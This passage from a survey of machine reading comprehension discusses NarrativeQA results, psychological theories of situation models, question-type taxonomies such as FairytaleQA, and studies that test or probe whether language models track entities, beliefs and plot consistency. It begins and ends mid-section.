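| 2021 | Mou and colleagues, question only | 16.8 |
| 2021 | Mou and colleagues, word matching and BART | 24.5 |
| 2021 | Mou and colleagues, best ranker and reader | 29.2 |
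| 2021 | Mou and colleagues, search with the true answer | 39.3 |

In 2021, BART scored higher with only the question than any 2017 system did with the text, so part of the improvement since 2017 came from better guessing. A fairer measure of progress is how much the text raises the score, which was less than one point in 2017 and 12.4 points in 2021.

The last row of the table comes from another oracle, in which Mou and colleagues included the true answer in the search query. This raised the score by ten points, so search was a large part of the problem, though exactly how large is uncertain. Including the answer favours passages that contain its words, which gives the reader a hint that no real search could provide. But the search still works by matching words, so it may miss a passage that implies the answer in other terms. Even with the answer in the query, the five best passages contained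 a reference answer word for word for only 36% of the validation questions, compared with 25% for the best ranker and 19% for plain word matching.

Even 39.3 is far below the 58.5 that Frermann's system reached on summaries. The systems differ, so the 19-point gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that search is only part of the explanation and that the reader also had trouble with scenes that imply an answer without stating it. Mou and colleagues also found that about three quarters of NarrativeQA's questions concern events, which their system handled worse than simple facts about characters.

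### When the whole story fits

Up to 2021, these systems never read a whole story, so length could affect them only by making the search harder. Longer context windows let researchers give a model more of the text and see the effect.

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini between 1,500 and 40,000 tokens of retrieved text for each of NarrativeQA's 10,557 test questions. They compared two elaborate methods with a simple one. ReadAgent, from *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent*, writes a short note on every page and then selects pages to reread. RAPTOR groups similar passages, summarises each group, then summarises the summaries, and searches both the passages and the summaries. The simple method finds the passages most similar to the question and puts them in story order.

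The simple method did best at every length and needed only a third of the tokens that ReadAgent used. Putting the passages in story order, as Kočiský and colleagues had done in 2017, gave better scores on every test than listing the most similar first. Across the three tests that Laitenberger and colleagues used, scores rose until the models received about 30,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. Up to that point, missing evidence lowered scores more than irrelevant text did.

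Studies that compare giving a model the whole story with giving it retrieved passages have had mixed results. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, all four small open models tested had higher ROUGE-L scores with the whole story, by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 16.4 without the story, 31.2 with retrieved passages and 35.2 with the whole story. In *Long-Span Question-Answering*, a model given an entire book also did better than one given retrieved passages or no text, although a language model had written most of the questions.

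*ComoRAG* (2025) has a less clear result. On 500 of NarrativeQA's test questions, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 27.3 when it received the whole story, cut off at 128,000 tokens if necessary. Three simple retrieval methods scored between 23.2 and 27.2. The paper's own method scored highest, at 31.4. It has the model write new search queries whenever it can't answer yet and keep notes on what it has found. The whole-story answers matched a reference exactly 7% of the time, against 15–18% for simple retrieval. Since the F1 scores were similar, the model may have written longer answers when it had the whole story.

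A model therefore doesn't need to search a story that fits in its context window, though searching can still help. Laitenberger and colleagues note that earlier comparisons also disagreed, depending on how well the models of the time handled long texts. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold the average NarrativeQA story twice, but the longest test story has about 405,000 tokens. A window of one million tokens can hold every story in the collection.

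The best of these newer scores, 31.4 and 35.2, are only a few points above the 29.2 of 2021, but the comparison is misleading because Mou and colleagues' system had trained on NarrativeQA's own questions and learned what its answers look like, while GPT-4o-mini had not. In Frermann's results, the BERT system's summary score fell from 58.5 to 48.6 when it trained on SQuAD instead of NarrativeQA's summaries. So GPT-4o-mini could understand a story much better than the 2021 system and still score about the same.

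### One name for several tests

A score "on NarrativeQA" may mean quite different things. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share data and models, lists two tasks, "summaries only" and "stories only". The example record there contains both texts, and researchers choose which one to give their model. Many also use only some of the questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a widely used collection of tests, uses the summaries and picks one question per story at random to save money.

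Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) also use the summaries in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*. They were studying how to answer many questions about one text faster, and the summaries work well for that. The table compares their version with four others.

| Source | What the model reads | Questions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glavas and colleagues | Summary, 737 tokens on average | All test questions | ROUGE-L |
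| *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* | Story of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, whole or in part | 40 training and validation stories | ROUGE-L |
| *ComoRAG* | Story up to 128,000 tokens, whole or in part | 500 test questions | F1 and exact match |
| Laitenberger and colleagues | 1,500 to 40,000 tokens of retrieved text | All test questions | Five measures, including F1 and ROUGE-L |
| *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* | Page notes and selected pages | Books and film scripts separately | ROUGE and a language-model judge |

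Two of these papers, both from 2026, tested Qwen3-8B and measured ROUGE-L. Glavas and colleagues report 72.7 with summaries, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* reports 35.2 with the whole story. Most of the difference probably comes from the length of the text, since the summaries are about a page long and the stories are at least 10,000 tokens. But Glavas and colleagues also put five example questions with answers before every summary, which shows the model how short the answers should be and how people phrase them. The papers also used different stories, and the 40 in the second paper are much shorter than average, so its 35.2 doesn't represent the full-story setting.

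In the summary setting, even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 67.9, above the 2017 human score of 57.0 and the oracle's 59.9. Unlike the oracle, which could only copy, the model can write an answer in the expected style. The comparison with people also slightly favours the model, as it did the 2017 systems. The summary setting therefore no longer separates good readers from excellent ones, at least when answers are scored by ROUGE-L.

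*Storyline Trees* (2026) uses another version, based on the corrected questions in LiteraryQA. For comparison with its own method, it gives a model the full text of a novel and asks for an answer of one or several words, with a brief explanation that cites evidence from the book. A language-model judge then decides only whether the answer means the same as a reference answer, so "He was stabbed in the stomach" could get full marks.

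## What must a reader keep track of to answer?

To say what killed Jacob in *Jacob's Ladder*, a reader of the script must connect a stabbing near the beginning with a death at the end. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what people remember that lets them make such connections. Several designers of machine tests have used this research to decide what to ask.

### Wording, stated facts and situation

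Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building a mental record of the text itself. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) credits two 1983 books with changing this view, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch.

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels of representation. The lowest is the wording, meaning the exact words and their grammar. Above it is the text base, the set of claims in the text, however they are worded. "Ann sold Ben a car" and "Ben bought a car from Ann" differ in wording but make nearly the same claim. The highest is the situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, which combines the text's claims with the reader's inferences. Readers can build a situation model of one particular restaurant visit using a script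 such as SAM's, which covers restaurant visits in general.

John Bransford and colleagues found evidence for the highest level in 1972, before it had a name. People listened to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later memory test, they often believed they had heard the same sentence with "it" in place of "them". People who had heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. The change from "them" to "it" alters the wording and the text base equally in both cases, so neither level can explain the difference. The scene can explain it, because if the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, and both versions describe the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the versions describe different scenes.

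In 1990, Fletcher and Chrysler tested memory for a text's wording, its claims and the situation it describes by having people choose between what they had read and an altered version. People did better than chance when the two differed only by a synonym, better still when they made different claims, and best when they described different situations.

Linking each sentence to the one before is not enough to produce a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a short text about two Danish fishmongers who get into a fight. One of them has a cousin in prison, once lived in Italy, and has a wife who has lost her bathing cap and double-parked her car. Every sentence mentions somebody from an earlier one, but readers can't form a picture of what is going on.

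Knowing the subject helps people form a mental picture of what a text describes. Schneider and Körkel found that German third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%. A reading score therefore partly reflects what the reader already knew.

### Time, place, character, cause and goal

In 1995, Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed a more detailed account, the event-indexing model, in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*. According to this model, readers connect a story's events in memory along the five dimensions of time, place, character, cause and goal. As Sang and colleagues describe it, the reader registers when and where each event happens, who is involved, how earlier events caused it and how it bears on the main character's goals. When the next event comes, the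 reader checks which of these entries have to change.

In the experiment that tested the model, readers grouped verbs from stories by which ones belonged together. The model predicts that readers will group two verbs together more often when their events share more of the five dimensions, and the results strongly supported this prediction.

Other experiments concern a single dimension. *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow) reports that readers follow a character's movements and answer questions faster about the parts of the scene near the character. *Events shape long-term memory for story information* (Smith, Kurby and Bailey, 2023) found that information from the same event is more closely connected in memory than information from different events.

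Zwaan and Radvansky noted in 1998 that theories described situation models as having many dimensions, but nearly every experiment had examined only one. Most studied either place or causes and goals, and very few studied time. The evidence that readers track individual dimensions was therefore stronger than the evidence that they combine all five into one model.

### Causes as a network

In 1985, the psychologists Trabasso and van den Broek proposed that readers connect a story's events in a causal network, not in a single chain like SAM's. An event can have several causes and effects, and causes can be far from their effects in the text. They found that people remember an event better, and consider it more important, if it has many causal links to the rest of the story.

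*The Achievement of Global Coherence through Local Causal Inferences in Narrative Comprehension* describes an experiment in which 757 pupils between third and twelfth grade rated how important each statement was to the story as a whole. Van den Broek used two stories with nearly identical content, one with its episodes in sequence and the other with them in a hierarchy, so the same statement had different links in each. The ratings showed that children understand the links within an episode before those between episodes. A test whose questions all concern single episodes would not measure the later ability.

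In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, Lorch used three priming experiments to compare the chain with the network. People recognise an event faster if they have just seen another event that they connect with it. Participants read short stories and then recognised events from them as quickly as possible. In a chain, only neighbouring events should speed each other up, while in a network a distant cause should help too. Lorch presents the results as evidence for the network.

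### A worked example

The following story was made up to show the levels at work:

> On Friday evening, Nora hid the last jar of her grandmother's plum jam behind the flour, because her brother Tom ate everything he found. The next morning, while she was at work, the kitchen shelf collapsed. Tom swept up the glass and drove to the market. When Nora came home, a jar of plum jam stood behind the flour. She spread some on a slice of bread and frowned. "Grandmother must have been in a hurry that year," she said, and Tom looked at the floor.

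The table shows a situation model of the story along the five dimensions. Italics mark what the reader has to supply.

| Event | Time | Place | Character | Cause | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora hides the jam | Friday evening | *Kitchen* | Nora | Tom eats everything he finds | *Keep the jam from Tom* |
| The shelf collapses | Saturday morning | Kitchen | None | Unknown | None |
| *The jar breaks* | *Saturday morning* | *Kitchen* | *None* | *The shelf collapses* | None |
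| Tom sweeps up and drives off | Saturday, *before Nora returns* | *Kitchen*, then market | Tom | *The jar broke* | *Get another jar* |
| *Tom puts a new jar behind the flour* | *Before Nora returns* | *Kitchen* | *Tom* | *The old jar is gone* | *Hide the loss* |
| Nora tries the jam | Saturday, after work | *Kitchen* | Nora | She finds a jar | *Eat* |

The text leaves out two of the six events, and the plot depends on both. The causal links also reach beyond neighbouring sentences. Nora's remark makes Tom look at the floor, but it embarrasses him only because of what happened in the second and third sentences. On Trabasso and van den Broek's account, readers should remember the collapse of the shelf better than the slice of bread, because the collapse sets off everything Tom does.

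A program can answer some questions about the story by matching their wording to the text. For example, "Where did Nora hide the last jar of her grandmother's plum jam?" repeats most of the first sentence, so a program can copy the answer from the end of the matching clause.

Other questions require the text base, because their answers follow from what the text states. To answer "Who was out when the shelf came down?", a reader has to know that "she" is Nora and that "came down" means "collapsed". To answer "On which day did the shelf collapse?", the reader has to combine "Friday evening" with "the next morning".

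"Why did Tom drive to the market?" needs the situation model, because the text doesn't state that the jar broke. So does "Who made the jam that Nora put on her bread?" The answer is the unknown person Tom bought it from, but a program that relies on matching words would probably answer "her grandmother", the only person in the story described as making plum jam. "What would Nora have found if the shelf had held?" also needs the model, because the reader must change one event and work out what follows.

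### Deciding what a reader should know

Question writers left to themselves would probably ask why Tom drove to the market. They would be less likely to ask whether the original jar was still whole on Saturday evening, because the answer is obvious, but a system that got it wrong would have misunderstood the story. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test designers generally look for difficult questions without specifying what a system ought to understand. In their view, NarrativeQA and DuoRC make word matching harder without ensuring that the questions cover what matters.

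They propose to begin with a list of what any reader of a story should know, which they call a template of understanding. It has four parts, based on the psychological research:

1. where people and things are over time, and where events take place;
2. which events happen, in what order, and how long each state lasts;
3. how events and states physically bring about others;
4. how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions.

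Trained people write answers to these questions for a particular story, and the test questions come from their answers. In one example, a dog named Rover runs out of the door, feels the rain and runs straight back in. The written answers include where Rover is at each point and that it is still raining at the end. They also explain that he ran inside because he was outside, things outside in the rain get wet, and most dogs prefer not to get wet.

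Dunietz and colleagues treat every "why" question as a comparison with something that could have happened instead. Asked why Tom drove to the market rather than staying at home, a reader can answer that the jar had broken. If the comparison is with walking there, the answer might be that he wanted to be back before Nora. When a reference answer leaves the comparison unstated, a reader who assumes a different one may be marked wrong for a good answer.

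In a trial with twelve stories, five people who recorded the events agreed well on what happened, in what order and why, but less well on which unstated events to include. Anyone recording the events of the jam story would also have to decide whether to include Tom's repair of the shelf.

Dunietz and colleagues then wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese schools, asking for each piece of information in at least two ways. XLNet, a language model from 2019, answered 37% of the questions correctly, though it had scored about 82% on RACE's own questions. People answered 96% correctly, and guessing would score 15%. When an answer counted only if the reworded version was also answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the human score only to 93%, so some of XLNet's correct answers were probably luck.

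The trial covers only two stories and one model, and its wrong options deliberately reused words from the passage, so it supports few conclusions about machines in general. The fall from 37% to 20% is still informative because both versions of a question ask about the same fact in the same passage. Today's models are far stronger, but they can be tested the same way, by asking each question in two versions.

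### Matching questions to the three levels

*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) uses van Dijk and Kintsch's levels to sort the skills that machine tests require. The wording level includes grammar and recognizing names. The text base includes working out what pronouns refer to and how events are ordered and caused. The situation model covers understanding characters' plans, the author's attitude and the theme, and linking the text to things outside it, for example by choosing the picture that fits a scene.

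They place questions that combine several facts at the level of the text base, because a reader can combine facts without forming a coherent picture of the whole. By this standard, a question that draws on two distant scenes of a film script may still test only the text base. The distance between the scenes makes the evidence harder to find, which is a separate difficulty.

One of their examples is a short story from MCTest in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and enters a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" can be answered from the wording alone. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to test the text base, since the reader has to connect "escaping" with the climb, but a system could answer "forest" by looking for a place. A third question, about what would have happened if the mother had been awake, concerns the situation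 model.

As the forest question shows, a designer may intend a question for one level and a system may answer it at a lower one. Sugawara and colleagues borrow a term from educational testing, substantive validity, for evidence that correct answers come from the process a test is meant to measure. They suggest several ways to obtain it:

- Change the passage slightly so that the same question has a different answer. If Tom had put the jar back instead of sweeping up glass, Nora's jam would be her grandmother's after all. A system that always says "her grandmother" would then get one version right and the other wrong.
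- Remove the information that a question is supposed to test. If people can still answer, the question doesn't test it.
- Ask about the steps as well as the conclusion, such as what broke before asking why Tom went to the market.
- Have the system explain its answer, including any general knowledge it used.

Sugawara and colleagues use the levels of human comprehension to describe what a test should measure, however a machine produces its answers. They do not claim that machines have to read as people do.

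### FairytaleQA's seven elements

FairytaleQA, which Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022) presented in *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, is the largest test that puts a reading theory into practice. It has 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales, for children from kindergarten to eighth grade. Five people with degrees in education, psychology or cognitive science wrote the questions after two weeks of training, supervised by three experts in literacy education. Each question belongs to one of seven types drawn from Paris and Paris's research on how children understand stories.

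The last two columns of the table give ROUGE-L scores on the test questions. The model is BART, which Mou and colleagues used on NarrativeQA and which is trained here on FairytaleQA. As with NarrativeQA, the human score measures how closely one person's answer matches another's.

| Type | Share | Example | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 11.1% | Who were the brother and sister living with after their mom died? | 75.7 | 86.4 |
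| Setting | 6.0% | Where did the man and his wife and two girls live? | 69.6 | 75.5 |
| Action | 31.6% | What did the cook do after she opened the hamper? | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| Outcome | 9.3% | What happened to Timmy after he got in the hamper? | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| Feeling | 9.7% | How did the princess feel in her new home? | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Cause | 27.8% | Why did the two mice come tumbling in, squeaking, and laughing? | 43.2 | 58.9 |
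| Prediction | 4.6% | How will the other animals treat the duckling? | 30.0 | 36.6 |

People also score lower on questions about causes than on questions about characters, because they word explanations in more varied ways than names. BART still fell furthest behind people on causes, scoring 15.7 points lower, compared with 10.7 points lower on characters.

Xu and colleagues also tried eleven questions about one story on 120 children in pre-kindergarten and kindergarten. Children who did well on some of the questions tended to do well on the others, and the results correlated strongly (0.76) with an established vocabulary test. This shows that the questions measure something stable about children's language. Xu and colleagues regard it as excellent evidence that the questions are valid, but a correlation with vocabulary can't show that they measure the understanding of stories in particular,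 and the test covered only one of the 278 stories.

FairytaleQA's design gives up some protection against word matching because the question writers read the stories themselves, section by section. For about 75% of the questions, the answer is a span of the text. BART scored 62.0 on these questions and 28.6 on the rest, whose answers the reader has to infer or rephrase. People scored 75.0 and 33.0 respectively. FairytaleQA covers the elements of a story more evenly than NarrativeQA, but a question about a cause can still be easy if the text contains the word "because".

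### What NarrativeQA asks about

NarrativeQA's question writers had no such list of types, so Mou and colleagues had five people label 1,000 of the questions by what they asked about. About 23% ask for facts about people or things, 34% for part of an event, such as who did it or where, and 41% for links between events (event relations). Another 3% concern the book as a whole. The table lists the types with the full-story ROUGE-L of their best system from 2021.

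| What the question asks for | Share | Example | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between people or things | 11.0% | What is the name of Mortimer Treginnis' sister? | 40.5 |
| Attribute of a person or thing | 12.0% | How old is Conan? | 34.1 |
| Person or thing in an event | 28.3% | Where was Armitage discovered alive? | 27.4 |
| Attribute in an event | 3.4% | Where does Lady Dedlock believe Esther to be? | 25.9 |
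| The action itself | 1.8% | What does Conan do to the Pictish village? | 29.6 |
| Order in time | 12.6% | What was Almayer doing when Mrs. Almayer snuck Nina away? | 28.0 |
| Cause | 12.6% | Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor? | 22.9 |
| Event that is part of another | 15.4% | What did Dain vow to come back and help Almayer with? | 23.0 |
| The book as a whole | 2.9% | Where did the majority of the story occur? | 23.1 |

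The shares depend partly on a labelling rule. When a question fitted two types, such as part of an event and an event relation, the labellers had to choose the relation if answering required understanding it. A different rule would have made the 41% smaller. Two people independently labelled 150 of the questions and agreed on 88%.

Causes have the lowest score, but only by a fraction of a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 126 questions. The larger difference is between event relations, at 23 to 28, and relations between people or things, at 40.5, and it has several possible explanations. The search may be partly responsible, since the passages it found for questions about causes contained less of the answers' wording. But answers about causes are also longer, so they are less likely to appear word for word in any passage and lose more marks for phrasing. Mou and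 colleagues report no human scores by type, but FairytaleQA's human scores suggest that people would score lower on causes too.

Mou and colleagues also tested BART in the summary setting, which removes the effect of the search. It scored 66.9 on all the test questions and 55.0 on those with a verb in one of the reference answers, which they took as a sign that the answer is an event. Search alone therefore does not explain the lower score on event questions, and the remaining 12-point gap may reflect both poorer understanding of events and the greater variety of ways to describe one.

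### What these questions leave out

A test that covered time, place, character, cause and goal perfectly would still cover only what happens in the story. In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) list fifty aspects of narrative in four areas: the story itself, narration (who speaks, and in what style), discourse (the order and pace of the telling) and situatedness (why and in what circumstances somebody tells the story). They found 78 tests related to narrative, 39 of them with available data, and estimate that these cover about 27% of their list. Nineteen tests concerned the story and only two concerned the narration.

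The 27% is a rough figure. Hamilton and colleagues used criteria so strict that they found no ready-made test of events, although NarrativeQA's questions are mostly about events. They also counted all fifty aspects equally, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how much each contributes to understanding. The imbalance between story and narration is probably more reliable than the percentage.

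Some tests cover characters' beliefs. The answer to NarrativeQA's question about Lady Dedlock is a belief (that Esther is dead), the template of Dunietz and colleagues includes beliefs, and researchers have built separate tests for them. But FairytaleQA has a question type for feelings and none for beliefs.

The tests cover theme less well. According to Sang and colleagues, it is one of the ten story elements that Paris and Paris identified, but it is not one of FairytaleQA's seven. Dunietz and colleagues leave a story's message out of their template, which they describe as a minimum. NarrativeQA has a few questions about theme. One asks for the major theme of *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, and the reference answer is "Social injustice". A reader could make a good case for "the power of reason" but would get no marks for it.

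Irony raises a similar problem, as the end of the jam story shows. Nora may believe the jam is her grandmother's and blame the taste on haste, or she may know what Tom did and be letting him know it. Both readings fit all six sentences, so "Who does Nora think made the jam?" has two defensible answers. Hamilton and colleagues call questions like this perspectival, and all but two of the tests they examined assume a single correct answer. Test designers have a practical reason to avoid perspectival questions, which are hard to mark fairly. As a result, the tests rarely measure whether a system detects the second reading.

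An unreliable narrator affects the answers to all the other questions. If Tom were such a narrator and said that he had gone to the market for bread, an attentive reader would give a different reason for his trip. Liu and colleagues, who use the same four areas, treat this as a problem of narration rather than of events. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a collection of first-person accounts from four kinds of text, which experts labelled for three increasingly abstract forms of unreliability. Six language models, tested with and without extra training, had great difficulty recognising them. Reference answers in plot tests usually follow the narrator's account, so a system that treats every statement as true is not marked down for it.

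### Does a right answer ever require the full model?

It is hard to find a single question that requires a reader to keep track of everything in a story. Answering "Why did Tom drive to the market?" requires remembering the broken jar and Tom's purpose, but not Friday evening or the slice of bread. A reader who had understood nothing might get part of the answer by knowing that people go to markets to buy things.

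A set of questions can require more of a reader than any single question in it. Sugawara and colleagues cite Christopher Burges's definition, under which a machine comprehends a passage if it can correctly answer any question about it that most native speakers could. No finite test can establish that a machine meets this definition. But if a system answers reworded questions consistently, gets the intermediate steps right and changes its answer when the passage changes, its success is harder to explain by luck or a shortcut. These checks provide more evidence of comprehension than a thousand more questions of one kind would.

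People may not build the full model either. The psychologists McKoon and Ratcliff argued in 1992 that readers automatically make only the inferences they need to connect nearby sentences, or those that readily available knowledge supplies. On this view, some readers of the jam story would not wonder how the new jar got behind the flour until somebody asked, and could then go back and work it out. A system with the text in front of it can do the same, so a right answer doesn't show whether it formed a situation model while reading or made the inference only when asked. Researchers need evidence other than answers to find out whether language models form such representations as they read.

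## Do language models track events and characters as they read?

Researchers can test whether a language model tracks events and characters by studying its output or its internal computations. To study its output, they write short stories in which the right answer depends on one thing, such as where an object is or what a character knows. To study its internal computations, they use activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes while it processes a text. A language model has layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the numbers for a token, taking other tokens into account. Anyone with a copy of a model can read and change these numbers. The leading American developers don't release copies of their strongest models, so outside researchers mostly do this work on smaller or older ones.

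### Objects in boxes

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tests one of the simplest parts of a situation model, keeping track of where things are. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve changes, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3." The model has to complete a sentence like "Box 3 contains". Kim and Schuster chose boxes because a model can't guess from general knowledge which box holds the car, whereas it may have learned that eggs often end up in a bowl. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. For comparison, a program picked up to three objects at random from those that the text mentions together with the box.

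GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), but it mostly repeated a box's original contents, as did the much smaller Flan-T5. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random program. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. When some changes moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, its accuracy fell quickly towards the program's with more changes.

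GPT-3.5 was trained on computer code as well as ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suspect that the code helped it track entities, because writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extends the test to the Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek model families and supports this explanation.

The box test is more like a puzzle than a story, and it has no human score. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to say where an object ended up. When they had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object in one place to 65.0% with three objects and three places. How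 recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to track rather than the length of the story.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored close to 100% at every level of story complexity. Smaller models, like people, did worse as the stories became more complicated. Across the eight Pythia models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. The models did about as well when the objects had invented names or didn't suit the scene, so they weren't relying on where such objects usually are.

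A model of 410 million parameters passed one tracking test, while a model more than 400 times as large had failed another. But Drożdż and Heilbron only checked whether the small models gave the right location a higher probability than a wrong one, which is easier than naming everything in a box. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people were asked after the story and apparently answered from memory, while a model always has the text available.

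### What a character wrongly believes

A reader also has to keep what a character knows separate from what is true. Psychologists' classic test of this in children is the Sally–Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the box has confused where the marble is with where Sally believes it is.

Researchers disagree about how well language models handle such stories. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2024 in which models solved some tasks of this kind and three from 2023 to 2025 that found shortcomings. Even a correct answer is weak evidence, because the Sally–Anne story is famous and a model may have learned the answer from its training data.

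Wording can also give the answer away. Suppose the question about the jam story is who Nora, before tasting the jam, thinks made it. The correct answer is her grandmother, and a program that only matches words would give that answer. It would give the same answer when asked who really made the jam, so a test has to include questions about both the belief and the facts.

### Plot holes

To notice a plot hole, a reader must remember an earlier part of a story well enough to see that a later part contradicts it. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, produced plot holes in existing stories as follows:

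1. A language model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts that the first act establishes and rates how much they matter later. Only facts of middling importance go forward, since changing a trivial one has no effect and changing a central one makes the story nonsensical.
3. It rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
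5. A model checks the altered lines, and at least three people then judge whether the story contradicts itself.

For the jam story, this method might keep the opening, where Tom eats everything he finds, and add a continuation in which he has never liked sweet things.

A model has to say whether a story contains a plot hole. In a harder version, it must also point to the faulty sentence and to one that it contradicts. People accepted about 70% of the altered stories. The main set has 207 of them and 207 unaltered stories, averaging 731 words, so always answering "no plot hole" scores 50%. A second set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words.

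Ahuja and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most struggled with the short stories, and on the longer ones almost all did little better than guessing. Letting o1 and o3-mini reason longer didn't help and sometimes lowered their scores. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show what current models can do.

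The models may have struggled mainly to find the contradictions rather than to understand them. Before a story went to the human judges, GPT-4o checked it with the altered lines marked, and the story went through only if GPT-4o reported an error at least four times out of five. GPT-4o could therefore usually recognise these contradictions when it knew where to look. Without the marks, a model may have to compare every sentence with every other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the length of the story. The scoring may also penalise careful readers, because it treats the unaltered stories as free of plot holes, and an old fairy tale may well contain a real one.

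### Probing: reading facts off the activations

To probe a model, researchers run it on many texts and save its activations at a chosen point. They label each text with a fact, such as whether a chest is empty, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations, without changing the model. If the probe is right about texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the fact.

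Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5 on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts describe seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other texts come from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games with keys, doors and chests. In TextWorld, a probe on T5 got every fact about an object right for 96.9% of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. In Alchemy, it was right about 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed, but it got all seven beakers right only 14.3% of the time.

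Kim and Schuster re-examined the Alchemy result and found that most of the cases were easy. Many beakers still had their original contents. Others were empty, often because an instruction had said to drain them, so their earlier contents didn't matter. These two groups made up 87.6% of the cases, and the probe was right about 86.8% of them. It was right about only 3.1% of the remaining cases, which require combining several sentences.

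A more elaborate probe can overstate what a model tracks, because the probe may be tracking the story itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the location of every object after each sentence of bAbI's simple stories. The best-known version of the probe carried information from one sentence to the next and had a built-in rule that an object is wherever its holder is. With activations from Qwen2.5-7B, it was right 98.1% of the time. Liu then replaced the activations with the model's fixed embeddings of the words in the current sentence, which contain nothing about the rest of the story, and the probe scored 98.5%. The probe could evidently follow the story without the model's activations, so its high score is no evidence that Qwen follows it. A simple probe without these aids was right only 42.0% of the time.

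### Intervention: changing the activations

A model may not use a fact that a simple probe finds in its activations. To check, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes. They often run the model on two texts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the output then changes in the way the copied information predicts, the model was using that information.

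Li and colleagues edited T5's activations using two Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text's run into the first text's run. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but after the copying, T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time. With unaltered activations, the figure was 37.9% for one text and 29.1% for the other. T5 was therefore using the information that a beaker was empty. Draining is one of the easy cases, though, so the experiment doesn't show that T5 can work out a beaker's contents from several steps.

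### How one model answers a question about belief

Prakash and colleagues used interventions to trace how Llama 3 70B answers a question about a character's belief. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Bob believes is in his own container, the answer is "beer". If it is about Carla's container, the answer is "unknown". Their account of the first case has four steps:

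1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for each character and container record the order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations for "beer" contain the order numbers of Bob and his container, as well as the drink's own number. This links the character, the object and its contents.
3. The question names Bob and his container, and their order numbers pass to the last token of the text. The model matches them with the numbers stored at the two drinks and retrieves "first drink".
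4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses this number to retrieve the word "beer".

The evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment with two stories. In the original story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the second story into the run on the original. The model answered "tea" when they did this after layer 56, but "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activations copied between layers 34 and 52 must have contained the drink's position and not the word.

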